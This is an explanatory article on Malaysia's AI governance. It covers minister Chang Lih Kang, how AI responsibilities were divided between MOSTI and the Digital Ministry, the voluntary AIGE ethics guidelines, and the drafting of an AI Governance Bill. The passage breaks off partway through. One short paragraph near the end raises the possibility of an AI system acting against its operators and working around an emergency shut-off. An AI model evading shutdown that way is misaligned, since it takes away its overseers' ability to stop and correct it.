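# Chang Lih Kang and Malaysia's AI governance and ethics guidelines

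## Chang Lih Kang and the Malaysian ministries responsible for AI

Chang Lih Kang is a Malaysian politician who has been Minister of Science, Technology and Innovation since 3 December 2022. On 20 September 2024 his ministry (MOSTI) launched the National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics (AIGE), the country's first national code for AI. The code is voluntary. Chang told reporters in May 2025 that the "ultimate goal" was for it to become enforceable law, though he had no timetable, according to The Vibes' *AI Governance Guidelines set as interim regulatory reference* (2025).

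The Digital Ministry under Gobind Singh Deo is drafting an AI Governance Bill, which Gobind expects to bring to Parliament by the first quarter of 2027 at the latest, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected by early 2027, says Gobind* (2026). Chang is not drafting the bill, but his views on AI still matter because he answers for the code that preceded it and sits in the cabinet. How much weight one of his statements deserves depends on what he had the authority to decide when he made it, and that changed considerably between 2022 and 2026.

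### Career

Chang earned a degree in civil engineering at Universiti Putra Malaysia and a master's in public administration at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore. He joined the People's Justice Party, led by Anwar Ibrahim, shortly after finishing his first degree. In 2008, aged 27, he won the seat of Teja in the Perak state assembly by 175 votes. He held it in 2013 with a majority of 2,082.

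In 2018 he left state politics for the federal seat of Tanjong Malim, until then a stronghold of the rival Barisan Nasional coalition, and won it by 5,358 votes. He kept the seat more narrowly in 2022, with 36% of the vote in a field of six. Anwar had made him a vice-president of the party in December 2018, and in 2022 party members elected him to the same post with the second-highest vote. When Anwar became prime minister that November, Chang joined the cabinet at MOSTI. His background is in engineering and administration, and his official biography indicates no specialism in computing or technology law.

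Chang still holds the post. Xinhua's *Malaysia prioritizes high-skill workforce as it eyes high-tech sector, says official* (2026) covers a press briefing he gave as minister on 10 November 2026 about the skills of Malaysian workers.

### MOSTI's early lead

Chang inherited the Malaysia National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021–2025, MOSTI's programme for building up AI in the country. Its entry in the OECD's register of national AI policies, *National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap (AI‑Rmap)* (2026), lists MOSTI as the lead. AI Malaysia's *About NAIO* dates the roadmap to August 2022, when Adham Baba was minister. Chang took over four months later, so his predecessors are mostly responsible for its contents.

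MOSTI also set up a National Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence Committee to coordinate and monitor the work. According to a case study by the International Science Council (2025), the committee's task is to speed up adoption, with the roadmap as a guide to promising uses in supply chains, health care, education, agriculture and finance. The Council's source for this is a 2022 government publication, which suggests that the committee, too, existed before Chang became minister.

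For some time afterwards, Chang spoke as the minister in charge of the whole field of AI. In a June 2024 speech, he promised that the government, through MOSTI, would provide the infrastructure, policies and incentives that AI needed (The Star, *Mosti to ensure AI infrastructure, policies in place, says Chang*, 2024). The launch of the AIGE three months later was consistent with that role, but by then the cabinet had a second minister whose responsibilities included AI.

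### The Digital Ministry and the National AI Office

Anwar reshuffled his cabinet on 12 December 2023 and took the digital portfolio out of the Communications and Digital Ministry. VietnamPlus' *Malaysia establishes digital ministry* reports that his reasons included the challenges of AI, a central government database and wider changes in the digital sector. A commentary published a week later by RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, also reports the split and names the new digital minister as Gobind Singh Deo of the Democratic Action Party, a partner of Chang's party in the governing coalition. Gobind, a lawyer, had been communications and multimedia minister in an earlier government. His new brief included AI and data centres, according to Azmi in *Malaysia’s tech hub ambition takes major leap with new ministry*.

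The reshuffle took nothing visible away from MOSTI, which kept its roadmap and went on preparing the code. The communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, told reporters the next day which agencies would go to Gobind. Malay Mail's *Fahmi* (2023) names three, all from Fahmi's old ministry: the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation, the internet domain registry MYNIC and the Department of Personal Data Protection. The reshuffle also created a place in government where AI policy could go later.

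Responsibility for AI moved to the Digital Ministry in stages. The cabinet approved a National AI Office (NAIO) under that ministry on 28 August 2024, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Launches National AI Office (NAIO)* (2024). When Chang launched the AIGE, MOSTI's national code, on 20 September, the cabinet had already decided to put the national AI office under another ministry.

Anwar opened the NAIO on 12 December 2024, exactly a year after the reshuffle. According to the launch statement, the office would bring AI into government, industry and society, improve "policy frameworks", and lead efforts in AI research and commercialisation, which is traditionally MOSTI's area. The office was provisional, and MyDIGITAL Corporation, a body attached to the Digital Ministry, was to guide it through its first year.

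In July 2025 Gobind also announced the next national AI plan, covering 2026–2030, the period after the roadmap. He said it would strengthen the ethical safeguards already in place. "We've already implemented guidelines," he said, according to The Vibes' *Upcoming AI action plan to bolster ethical standards, says Gobind* (2025). Within three years, AI planning had passed from one ministry to the other, and the digital minister was presenting existing guidelines as a base for his own plan.

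### AI Malaysia

The provisional arrangement lasted more than a year, and the NAIO was still under MyDIGITAL in June 2026. That month Gobind told Bernama, the national news agency, that making the office permanent would give it authority to oversee and coordinate AI affairs. He described it as the institution for "policies, governance and the ecosystem of AI". At the end of the month Anwar announced a wider digital plan that made the Digital Ministry the lead agency for turning Malaysia into an AI-powered nation by 2030, according to Malaysia Sun's *Malaysia launches digital action plan to drive AI growth*.

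On 28 July 2026 Anwar launched the permanent body, AI Malaysia Berhad ("Berhad" marks a limited company in Malay). Xinhua's *Technology, AI advances must be balanced with human values, national identity* (2026) calls it the formal institutionalisation of the NAIO. GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute* describes it as a permanent corporation under the Digital Ministry. The action plan for 2026–2030 came out at the same event.

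AI Malaysia's *FAQ* sets out six functions:

- strategy, policy and foresight
- carrying out the action plan and coordinating it across ministries
- governance, trust and assurance
- international affairs and partnerships
- building national AI capability
- a new AI safety institute, which is to help regulators and organisations evaluate the risks of AI systems

The first three cover most of what Chang claimed for MOSTI under the word "policies" in June 2024. The FAQ also gives AI Malaysia the task of resolving issues that cut across ministries, so a company that answers to Gobind is formally responsible for settling disagreements about AI between MOSTI and other ministries. It is unclear whether a company can settle a dispute between two cabinet ministers in practice, and AI Malaysia has existed for only a few months.

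### What MOSTI kept

Neither Chang nor Gobind seems to have explained publicly how their ministries divide responsibility for AI. The closest thing to an official account is *AI Governance and Innovation* by Hasnol Zam Zam Ahmad (2026), MOSTI's secretary-general and most senior civil servant. In his account, MOSTI handles research and development, which covers innovation, talent, infrastructure and the readiness of technical platforms. The Digital Ministry handles what he calls "downstream digitalisation", meaning the rollout of infrastructure and digital services. The NAIO coordinates, with support from MOSTI and the ministries for trade, higher education and the economy.

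Ahmad writes that both ministries shape ethical standards and operational policies, and that both are using the AIGE to align policy and regulation. His account is the best evidence that the code became a joint concern after MOSTI launched it, but it gives little indication of who drafted it. It also calls for some caution, because a secretary-general writing for a government-linked magazine is unlikely to complain about a sister ministry. The article appeared in August 2026 but describes the NAIO as founded "last year", so Ahmad must have written it in 2025, before AI Malaysia existed and when leadership of AI governance was less settled than it is now.

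His list of projects gives a more concrete idea of what MOSTI does:

- The Malaysia AI Sandbox gives start-ups, agencies and researchers a place to try out AI systems with help on regulation. It sits under MRANTI, a research and technology agency.
- The Malaysia AI Consortium, launched in May 2024, joins universities, government and industry in applied research.
- With the Ministry of Health, MOSTI is developing a medical language model, trained on anonymised clinical data, to support diagnosis and triage in public hospitals and clinics.
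- MRANTI and the research centre MIMOS lead work on a Malay-language model for government use.

Ahmad adds that MOSTI is increasing its investment in language models, AI chips and other technology that Malaysia would control itself.

Chang's public statements in 2026 stay mostly within these bounds. In June, he said in Johor Baru that MOSTI would keep its focus on research and development (The Star, *Emphasis on R&D needed to ensure technological sovereignty, says Chang*, 2026). In August, he said in Ipoh that the government was concentrating on technology skills for people aged 18 to 40 and had no specific programmes yet to introduce younger children to AI or robotics (The Star, *Govt focusing on tech skills for those aged 18 to 40*, 2026). This seems at odds with Anwar's statement eleven days earlier, at the launch of AI Malaysia, that AI adoption must begin in schools.

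Ten days later Chang told a conference of technologists that Malaysia must go beyond adopting AI and develop the technology itself, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia must go beyond mere AI adoption, develop technological solutions* (2026). The Digital Ministry's action plan also aims for the country to be more than an adopter, but according to GovInsider it focuses on shaping how the region governs and deploys AI, while Chang focuses on developing the technology. The two ministries divide their work roughly along these lines, and their speeches show this more clearly than any document that assigns their duties.

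The ministries' responsibilities still overlap. In the same speech, Chang spoke of "agile governance" and "enabling policies" as part of his ministry's vision. He also promoted Malaysia as a site for data centres, which had been in Gobind's brief from the start, and cited more than 140 billion ringgit (about $34.5 billion) in data centre and cloud investments approved between 2021 and 2025.

### Where the two overlap

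Skills are the most obvious case of overlap. Talent is on Ahmad's list for MOSTI and was Chang's main theme in August and November 2026, while "capability development" is one of AI Malaysia's six functions. The budget papers show the same overlap at a lower level. The Ministry of Finance's *Anggaran Perbelanjaan Persekutuan 2026*, the federal spending estimates, makes the Digital Ministry responsible for policies and programmes to develop digital talent and spread the use of digital technology among the public. The previous year's volume, *Anggaran Perbelanjaan Persekutuan 2025*, shows MOSTI running its own outreach, such as National Science Week and a national technology competition for the public. Science fairs and courses in using AI are different, but a ministry that runs one can easily start running the other.

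Standards are a less visible case, but probably a more important one for AI governance. Ahmad reports that MOSTI leads the national steering committee on international (ISO) standards for AI, and he groups those standards with the AIGE as a "soft approach" that complements possible legislation. AI Malaysia also lists standards among the tasks of its safety institute. If the future law relies on technical standards, both ministries will have grounds to claim a say in them.

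There has been little public criticism of the overlap. The Star's *It's all systems go for digital thrust* (2025), a profile of Gobind's ministry, reports that people asked at its creation whether Malaysia needed a separate digital ministry when it already had MOSTI under Chang. That was a fair question, but it is not a documented complaint that the two ministries duplicate or obstruct each other's work. By late 2026 the main responsibilities were fairly settled, with Gobind's side handling AI policy, legislation and safety testing, and Chang handling research, technology development and some of the work on skills.

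| Date | Who | Responsibility for AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | MOSTI, under Adham Baba | Issues the roadmap for 2021–2025 |
| 3 December 2022 | MOSTI, under Chang | Takes over the roadmap |
| 12 December 2023 | Digital Ministry, under Gobind | Begins work with AI in its brief; MOSTI keeps the roadmap |
| 28 August 2024 | Cabinet | Approves the NAIO under the Digital Ministry |
| 20 September 2024 | MOSTI, under Chang | Launches the AIGE |
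| 12 December 2024 | NAIO, under the Digital Ministry | Starts coordinating AI work across government |
| 28 July 2026 | AI Malaysia, under the Digital Ministry | Replaces the NAIO; takes on AI strategy, governance, the 2026–2030 plan and safety testing |
| Late 2026 | Digital Ministry, under Gobind | Drafts the AI Governance Bill |
| Late 2026 | MOSTI, under Chang | Runs research and technology development; shares work on skills |

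## What the national AI roadmap and the ethics guidelines say

The AIGE guidelines began as one task in MOSTI's *Malaysia National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021-2025 (AI-RMAP)* (2021), which the ministry wrote with Universiti Teknologi Malaysia (UTM) and PIKOM, the technology industry's association. Asia Society dates the drafting to between December 2020 and March 2021. Chang inherited the finished roadmap with three years left to run. The guidelines can more fairly be credited to him, since MOSTI launched them under him and they cite events of 2023 and 2024.

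### The roadmap

The main goal was an "AI innovation ecosystem" that would help make Malaysia a high-technology, high-income country. Government, universities, industry and society were to build it together. The roadmap has six strategies:

- establish AI governance
- advance research and development
- expand digital infrastructure
- train and attract AI talent
- spread awareness and adoption of AI
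- start a national innovation hub, with AI-driven supply chains as its first focus

The roadmap's economic target is for Malaysia's economy to grow about 30% faster, which is much less than a 30% larger economy. The target comes from a McKinsey-based simulation in which the economy grows by 4.4% a year and AI adds another 1.2 percentage points. The planners called this a 30% increase in growth, though it is closer to 27%, and adopted it as a minimum. Bernama's *Malaysia's AI Roadmap 2021-2025 Achieves 63 Pct Completion Milestone* (2024) does not make the distinction clear, reporting an expected "30 per cent increase in gross domestic product (GDP) estimates". In the same report, the deputy science minister, Mohammad Yusof Apdal, concedes that AI's specific contribution is hard to determine.

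According to the roadmap, Malaysia had no central structure for coordinating AI, and agencies planned their projects in isolation and wasted money as a result. In a 2021 survey with 173 valid responses, 58% of organisations had done nothing to establish regulations and ethical frameworks for AI.

As a remedy, the roadmap proposed an AI Coordination and Implementation Unit, which would be the "apex government body on all matters related to AI" and answer directly to the science minister. This would have given Chang formal authority over AI across government. The OECD's entry on the roadmap, *National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap (AI‑Rmap)*, still listed the unit as "proposed" in April 2026. In practice, MOSTI's blockchain and AI committee oversaw the work.

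The governance strategy also called for a consultation platform, cybersecurity policies for government AI projects, rules for sharing data, and a code of ethics with an accompanying guideline. The roadmap named the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation, which was outside MOSTI, as the lead agency for the code and guideline. Chang's ministry therefore took on work assigned to another agency when it published the AIGE.

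According to the deputy minister, the government had carried out 63% of the roadmap's initiatives, under more than 24 action plans, by the third quarter of 2024. This seems to be the only overall figure, and it does not measure whether the initiatives worked. MOSTI does not seem to have published a final figure for the end of 2025.

*Charting a cohesive national strategy for AI* (2024), an article carried by the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA), argued that generative AI had made it necessary to update the roadmap. Chang was still relying on the roadmap in August 2025, four months before it expired. According to Bernama's *Malaysia Aims To Be In Top 20 AI Economies By 2030* (2025), he presented it as the way for Malaysia to become one of the top 20 AI economies by 2030, with contributions of more than 60 billion ringgit to GDP.

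The OECD's list of *AI initiatives from Malaysia* describes the National AI Action Plan 2026–2030, which replaces the roadmap, as a move from building readiness to delivering results.

### How MOSTI made the guidelines

MOSTI developed the AIGE with UTM and representatives of government agencies, universities and industry, according to TechNode Global. The government bodies listed in the acknowledgements of MOSTI's *National Guidelines on AI Governance & Ethics* include the Digital Ministry, the data protection department, the attorney general's chambers and the anti-corruption commission. The acknowledgements also list people from Microsoft, Intel, Salesforce and Petronas, two business lobbies (the Asia Internet Coalition and the US-ASEAN Business Council), and one consumer association.

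To show why Malaysia needed guidelines, MOSTI cites a 2021–2022 study in which 84% of respondents disagreed that AI systems were secure and 92% disagreed that AI policies and regulations had been properly reviewed. There is some reason to doubt these figures, because they match the shares of organisations in the roadmap's survey that did not report fully implementing almost identical measures. In that survey, 16.3% reported full implementation for security and 7.8% for policy review, which leaves 84% and 92% after rounding. The study's other two figures, on privacy and a dedicated task force, match in the same way.

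Someone seems to have counted every organisation that had not *fully* implemented a measure as disagreeing, including those that had partly implemented it. There may be another explanation, since MOSTI gives the sample as 800 respondents and the roadmap gives 173. But the figures are weak evidence that the public distrusted AI.

The same page of the AIGE gives March 2024 as the expected launch date, which MOSTI missed by six months. Deputy Prime Minister Fadillah Yusof launched the guidelines on 20 September 2024. Malaysiakini's *Launch of AIGE Guidelines* (2024) gives the venue as a hotel in Putrajaya, the administrative capital. Fadillah called the guidelines a code of ethics "as a regulatory measure", according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia launches national guidlines on AI governance, ethnics*, but this overstates their force because they are voluntary.

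### Aims and principles

The AIGE has more than one definition of AI. The introduction repeats the roadmap's definition of AI as "a suite of technologies that enables machines to demonstrate intelligence", adapt to new circumstances and amplify human abilities. A later section uses the OECD's definition, which covers machine-based systems that generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The OECD's is more useful because a reader can tell whether a product falls under it. A credit-scoring tool clearly does, but it is unclear whether such a tool enables a machine to "demonstrate intelligence".

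The guidelines have five objectives:

- support the roadmap
- help people put the seven principles of responsible AI into practice
- build trust in AI
- manage the risks of developing and deploying it
- maximise its benefits for productivity, growth and competitiveness

The seven principles also come from the roadmap. MOSTI says they support the ethics recommendation that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. The AIGE explains them in more detail:

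| Principle | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Design systems to avoid bias or discrimination, taking account of age, gender, religion and ethnicity |
| Reliability, safety and control | Test systems thoroughly, make them fail safely, assess their risks, and keep humans ultimately in control where the stakes are high |
| Privacy and security | Obtain consent for personal data where necessary, protect the data throughout the system's life, and build in safeguards from the design stage |
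| Inclusiveness | Develop tools that suit vulnerable groups, and recruit a diverse range of developers and decision makers |
| Transparency | Disclose that AI is part of a decision, its purpose, its training data and how it is maintained, and let people challenge the result |
| Accountability | Developers, owners and other "AI actors" answer for a system's success or failure |
| Pursuit of human benefit and happiness | Use AI to improve lives, avoid malicious uses, and keep human oversight of decisions, design or overall operation |

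MOSTI ties the AI principles to the Federal Constitution and to the Rukun Negara, the five national principles proclaimed in 1970. If the AI principles conflict with the Constitution, the Constitution prevails. Some of the pairings with the Rukun Negara are strained, such as matching loyalty to king and country with transparency.

### Users, policy makers and developers

The main guidance in the AIGE comes in separate parts for three audiences. The first is end users, a category that includes organisations as well as individuals. Most of the advice to them is general: understand your needs, protect personal data, don't adopt AI because of hype. The list of consumer rights is more specific. Consumers should be able to:

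- know when an algorithm uses their personal information to make offers or decisions, or passes it to third parties
- object, and receive an explanation
- have their personal data deleted
- deal with a human instead of an AI system
- obtain redress and compensation for damage
- go to court as a group
- complain to a supervisory authority or take legal action

Developers and deployers "must" set up systems that make these rights available. This is worded like a statute, but a voluntary guideline cannot create a right to compensation, and MOSTI does not name the supervisory authority. The section makes more sense as an outline of what a future law could contain. Proposals for such a law follow it, including compulsory disclosure of generative AI and liability for harmful content.

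The second audience is policy makers, a term MOSTI uses broadly enough to include a company that sets rules for its own suppliers. Under the guidelines, policy makers should consult the people affected, assign responsibilities, audit systems and set performance measures. A sample checklist gives possible rules for each principle, such as compulsory audits of training data and protection for whistleblowers.

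This part also covers risk, and MOSTI takes most of its approach from the European Union's AI Act. Systems that pose an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring or real-time facial recognition, "must be prohibited". High-risk systems need heavy regulation, and low-risk ones need only basic transparency. Because the guidelines are voluntary, they cannot prohibit anything, so the categories are useful mainly for organisations to sort their own systems. MOSTI also tells policy makers to assess the risk of each system, but leaves the method largely to them.

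The guidance for developers and suppliers, the third audience, is more practical. They should check that their data is representative, validate a model on data it was not trained on, monitor it after release, and build in an emergency shut-off. They should also document their choices and report on the system's behaviour. If a client has not asked for any of this, MOSTI advises the contractor to educate the client and negotiate responsible-AI clauses into the contract. This is sensible, but the contractor's ability to do it depends on their bargaining power.

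### A bank that screens loan applications

MOSTI's examples of ethical problems in the AIGE include customers who want to know why they were refused credit, and banks that rely on machine-led decisions without disclosing it.

The developer should train the tool on representative data, test it for bias and be able to explain its results. One suggested measure of fairness is the difference in acceptance rates between groups. If the tool approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 15 percentage points. MOSTI does not say how large a gap is acceptable.

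The measure can also conflict with the roadmap's idea of fairness. In the roadmap's loan example, applicants in similar financial circumstances should get the same recommendation. If the women who apply have lower incomes on average, a tool could treat applicants with equal incomes the same and still produce the 15-point gap. Closing the gap might then require treating people with equal incomes differently. A developer who wants to comply would have to choose between closing the gap and treating equal incomes equally, and neither document explains how to choose.

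The bank should tell applicants that it uses AI, what the tool is for and what data it relies on. It should ensure that a person can review decisions, protect applicants' data, and give them a way to object. The bank is an "end user" of the developer's product, but it also deploys the tool on its own customers, so it cannot reasonably leave these duties to the developer. The rejected applicant should be able to get an explanation, speak to a person, challenge the decision and seek compensation if it harmed her.

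The AIGE sets no fine for a developer or bank that ignores it, and no office handles complaints about breaches. The applicant has to rely on existing law. MOSTI points to the Personal Data Protection Act 2010, which covers commercial transactions, and the Consumer Protection Act 1999. The data protection principles, as MOSTI summarises them, would let her see her own data but do not give her a right to an explanation of an automated decision. Her bank also answers to the central bank, Bank Negara Malaysia, which MOSTI lists among the bodies that should apply the national guidance in their sectors. A rule from Bank Negara would matter far more to the bank than the AIGE does.

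### The advisory body and the next steps

The AIGE does propose an institution that could have filled part of this gap, an Independent Advisory Agency free of commercial and political interests. The agency would advise the government, monitor developments in AI, set standards and mediate between the public and developers. It could also "intervene when necessary", though MOSTI does not explain what powers it would have. A feasibility study was to come first.

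It is unclear whether anyone carried out that study, and there is no clear sign that the government set up the agency. The government did create the National AI Office and its successor, AI Malaysia, which took on some of the advisory work. But both belong to the Digital Ministry's side of government, so they lack the independence that the proposal was meant to provide.

The closing section, "Moving Forward", has four proposals:

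- a public platform to collect feedback and improve the guidelines
- separate guidelines and codes of ethics for each industry
- closer links between responsible AI and companies' environmental and social commitments
- international harmonisation of AI regulation, certification and accreditation

The section has no deadlines or budgets and does not assign the work to particular agencies. A chart elsewhere in the document schedules guidelines for each priority sector in 2024–2025. MOSTI leaves the details of the principles to the sectors, so without these guidelines a hospital or a bank has to work out for itself what "fairness" requires.

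### Criticism

The day after the launch, The Star's *Expert* (2024) reported the views of Azree Nazri, a researcher at Universiti Putra Malaysia. He called the policy pivotal for the country's AI industry, but argued that the code of ethics should extend beyond government entities to the private sector. On paper, the code already covers the private sector, with a part addressed to developers and suppliers. His point is stronger if he meant that companies should have to comply. The same name appears among the AIGE's contributors, so he was not a complete outsider.

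The AIGE itself contains harsher criticism. Several paragraphs around the explanation of the principles appear to be reviewers' comments that nobody removed. One begins "We would appreciate the clarification". Another complains that the meaning of the principles varies from section to section, and suggests a single explanation modelled on UNESCO's. The complaint is fair, since accountability means compliance with "AI Acts" in one place, although Malaysia has no such act, and taking responsibility for unintended harm in another.

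According to a third passage, business software companies "like Salesforce" may be unable to know how their customers use data, and responsibilities should be divided accordingly. This is a reasonable point about supply chains, and it applies directly to the developer and the bank in the loan example. But a Salesforce representative was among the contributors, and a national guideline should not present what looks like a company's submission as the government's own view.

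Other parts also needed more careful editing. The list of existing laws relevant to AI includes the Adoption Act 1952, which is about adopting children. The four case studies of good practice all come from companies with people among the contributors, and they read like marketing. WISE AI, which sells identity checks to banks, reports "no bias" in its data collection, but MOSTI does not show how anyone tested this.

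MOSTI's general answer to shortcomings is that the AIGE is a "living document" that it will regularly review and update. That is a fair defence of a first edition in a fast-moving field, and MOSTI explicitly left policy on generative AI, including intellectual property, to the next version. Two years later, no second edition seems to have appeared. Revising the text would also not solve the main problem, which is that the guidelines are voluntary. MOSTI argues at length in the AIGE that a lack of regulation leads to unfair practices, unsafe applications and a loss of public trust, and it describes voluntary guidelines as a complement to law. By that standard the AIGE was always incomplete, and Chang has treated it as a step towards legislation.

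### Uptake

The clearest evidence of uptake comes from the Digital Ministry. The National AI Office's *Practical Guide* introduces the seven principles to organisations that are considering AI. In 2025, Gobind described the AIGE to Bernama as something "which we launched last year", although MOSTI launched it.

A separate AI Code of Ethics followed in July 2026, though the roadmap had planned for one by 2025. The National AI Office describes it as an "operational bridge" between the AIGE's principles and the way organisations design and deploy AI. The code is also voluntary. It may make the principles easier to apply, but it gives the rejected loan applicant no new place to complain.

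Two Malaysian law firms explained the AIGE to readers within about ten weeks of its launch, in LHAG's *Insight into Malaysia’s Newly Launched AI Governance & Ethics Guidelines* and a November 2024 overview by Rahmat Lim & Partners (2024). This suggests that companies with good legal advice knew about the voluntary code, but it doesn't show that they followed it. There seems to be no published count of the organisations that have adopted the AIGE, and no study of whether those that did have changed how they build or use AI.

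## Chang's statements on an AI law and what the government has drafted

Chang has spoken in favour of an AI law since July 2023, but he soon became vaguer about when Malaysia should have one. The AI Governance Bill that Gobind's ministry is preparing would make much of the AIGE binding. It does not appear to include compulsory labels on AI-generated material, the measure Chang emphasised most in 2023.

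### From a possible Bill to a code of ethics

In July 2023, Chang told The Star that MOSTI was considering leading the drafting of a Bill on AI (*Law on AI being studied*, 2023). He wanted all content made wholly or partly by AI to be labelled. On the misuse of AI in elections, he said that laws could include "severe penalties" for people who use AI tools to spread false information, according to The Malaysian Insight's *Govt mulling laws to regulate AI* (2023). Malay Mail overstated the Star interview by reporting that MOSTI "is preparing a Bill". There is no sign that MOSTI produced a draft.

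By October he was more cautious. After an MP asked in the Dewan Rakyat, the elected lower house, how the government monitored AI, Chang wrote on Facebook that MOSTI was examining whether Malaysia needed an AI Act. He called standards and legislation complementary and warned that relying on law alone would slow innovation, according to Bernama's *Mosti Developing Code Of Ethics, Governance For Ai, Expected To Be Ready* (2023).

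Speaking to reporters at a forum for Asian human rights defenders on 1 November, he promised a framework that would protect human rights and hold violators accountable, as The Vibes' *AI* (2023) reported. He also said that AI used for content moderation and censorship could restrict free expression, and offered as a remedy the code of ethics that MOSTI was already preparing. His own July proposal, a law with severe penalties for falsehoods, could also restrict free expression.

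At the end of the year, Chang said in The Star's *An eye on AI* (2023) that regulation was "the end goal" and the code was the first step. He added that strict rules would discourage innovators and businesses from taking risks.

### The soft approach

Chang's fullest statement against early legislation is a written reply to S Kesavan, an MP from his own coalition. Kesavan had asked whether Malaysia would table a specific law to stop people using AI for illegal activities. Chang replied that the government preferred a "soft approach" of standards and codes of ethics to a "hard approach" of law enforcement. He said existing laws such as the Communications and Multimedia Act and the Personal Data Protection Act already covered AI, according to Harapan Daily's *Government prefers soft approach in monitoring AI tech*.

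Chang probably wrote the reply in 2024. He described the guidelines in it as already developed, and in October 2023 he had expected them to be ready the following year.

Gobind shared Chang's preference. In July 2024 he told MPs that setting guidelines was different from imposing strict regulation, and pointed to the "light touch" approach of other countries, according to Scoop's *AI guidelines will be set to ensure safe use, development* (2024).

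When reporters at the AIGE's launch that September asked Chang why the government had not made the guidelines law, he said existing laws were adequate. He wanted companies to treat the AIGE as "a discipline to adhere to" before any new law, and hoped that certain parts would eventually become law, according to The Star's *AIGE to serve as initial reference for industries, AI players* (2024).

### The May 2025 press conference

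On 3 May 2025 Chang took questions after an entrepreneurs' summit at a school in Ipoh. Bernama published *No Plans Yet For AI Law, AIGE Currently In Use* (2025) that evening. The Star's report the next day, *Urgent need for AI law* (2025), had the opposite emphasis.

Both headlines are misleading. Chang said that there was "no clear time frame yet" for an AI law, but that an enforceable law was "our eventual goal". Neither report quotes him calling a law urgent or saying that there were no plans for one. He came closest to urgency when he said that technology was moving fast and "we need to try and catch up". The longer quotation in The Star's *Tweaks needed in existing laws to regulate AI, says minister* (2025) shows that this remark was about amending existing laws, including the Communications and Multimedia Act and the Penal Code.

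The reports also differ on what industry had agreed to. In The Star's direct quotation, companies agree that the AIGE "should be enacted" eventually, while in Bernama's paraphrase they have agreed to adhere to it. The direct quotation is the better evidence. The difference matters because a company could easily support a future law without following the voluntary code today.

Free Malaysia Today's *No plans yet for law on misuse of AI, says minister* (2025) includes an earlier warning from an official at the National Anti-Financial Crime Centre, not Chang, that scammers are profiting from AI. Chang spoke more generally of people using AI to commit cybercrimes.

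Chang does not seem to have commented publicly on the Bill in 2026. In his August speech to technologists, he called for Malaysia to develop AI responsibly and said that data centres must account for energy, water and nearby communities. Bernama's *Malaysia Must Evolve Beyond Adopting AI To Create Global Impact* (2026) mentions no law. The most likely reason is that Gobind is responsible for the Bill, and Chang's silence is not evidence that he opposes it.

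From late 2023 to May 2025, Chang consistently wanted an eventual AI law and worried about innovation. He had become less urgent about the law between July and October 2023, before the Digital Ministry existed, so losing the AI portfolio cannot explain his greater caution. It does explain why MOSTI never drafted the Bill. Chang called existing laws adequate in September 2024 but said eight months later that they might need amending.

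### Would early regulation hurt start-ups?

Chang argues that Malaysia's AI industry is still new, and that enforcement at this stage would disrupt innovation and hold back start-ups. In Ipoh he added that in a new field "we are unsure whether some things are right or wrong". This second point is stronger, because a detailed law passed in 2023 could have fixed the wrong rules in place. In the reported statements, he gave no example of a start-up that regulation had harmed.

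The main objection to a voluntary code is that it does little about the companies most likely to cause harm, because it carries no fines, as CyberPeace's *Malaysia's First AI Law Is Coming. Here's What's Actually in It* (2026) points out. A start-up that pays to test its product can lose business to one that skips the tests. The laws Chang cites mostly deal with people who misuse technology or personal data, and do not give developers a general duty to check an AI system before releasing it.

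Tengku Mohd Tengku Sembok, a computer scientist at the International Islamic University Malaysia, took a middle position. He told The Star in 2023 that a code would help organisations prepare for a law, which would take time to pass through Parliament. He wanted the law to follow, along with a professional board for computing like the one that oversees engineers. Engineering projects need a qualified engineer's approval because they affect people's safety, and he thought digital systems now affected it too.

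Chang's argument holds against a law that imposes the same heavy duties on everyone, but it is much weaker against the kind the government is now planning, which would adjust duties to risk and give small companies a supervised place to experiment. A code was a reasonable start in 2023. By 2026 the industry had had two years with the AIGE, and the case for more delay had weakened.

### The harms Chang has discussed

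Most of the harms Chang mentions come from people misusing AI: election misinformation, undisclosed AI-generated content, cybercrime and violations of rights. In 2023, he also listed data privacy among the subjects for a law. He is optimistic about jobs. In February 2025, he acknowledged public concern that AI could replace human roles but said earlier technological revolutions had created new opportunities, according to Bernama's *Don't Fear AI, Embrace It* (2025).

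Chang does not seem to have spoken publicly about loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot stop it. The AIGE recommends that developers provide human control and an emergency shut-off, so his ministry has dealt with part of the problem as good engineering practice. A shut-off is less reassuring if the system can work around it, and the AIGE does not address that possibility.

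### The Bill's timetable

The National AI Office (NAIO) would first send proposals to Gobind, who would then take a paper to the Cabinet. Work on the Bill would follow if the Cabinet agreed, according to The Sun's *NAIO to submit AI law proposal to Gobind by month-end*. MyDIGITAL's *Request for Proposal (RFP): The Development of the AI Governance Bill* shows that the government also sought outside consultants to identify gaps in existing laws and support the drafting.

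On 24 November 2025, less than seven months after Chang said there was no time frame, Gobind told the Dewan Rakyat that he hoped to present a legislative framework to the Cabinet by June 2026. The framework would separate matters that needed a new law from those that regulations or standards could handle and those that needed no legislation. "We do not want laws that limit innovation," he said, according to Bernama's *AI Legislative Framework To Be Presented To Cabinet In June 2026* (2025).

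The reporting that day was again confusing. The Star's *Bill to regulate AI risks nearly complete, says Gobind* (2025) reported that drafting was almost finished. Three months later Anwar said that the Bill was still at an early drafting stage and that a parliamentary select committee would examine it, according to Malay Mail (2026). In July 2026 the consultancy Access Partnership (2026) still described it as "pre-drafting". Perhaps Gobind meant that the policy framework was nearly complete, since the legal text clearly wasn't.

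The date for bringing the Bill to Parliament also slipped, consistent with Chang's prediction that a law would take time. In February 2026 the ministry expected to table it that year, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI Governance Bill to be tabled in Parliament this year* (2026). By September, Gobind expected to table it by the first quarter of 2027, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). In October he said early 2027. On 24 November 2026 he was still telling Parliament what the Bill would do, and there is no sign that he has tabled it since.

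### What the Bill would cover

The consultation paper that the NAIO published on 10 July 2026 is the most detailed guide to the Bill, though the final text may differ. The public had three weeks to respond, which is short for the country's first general AI law.

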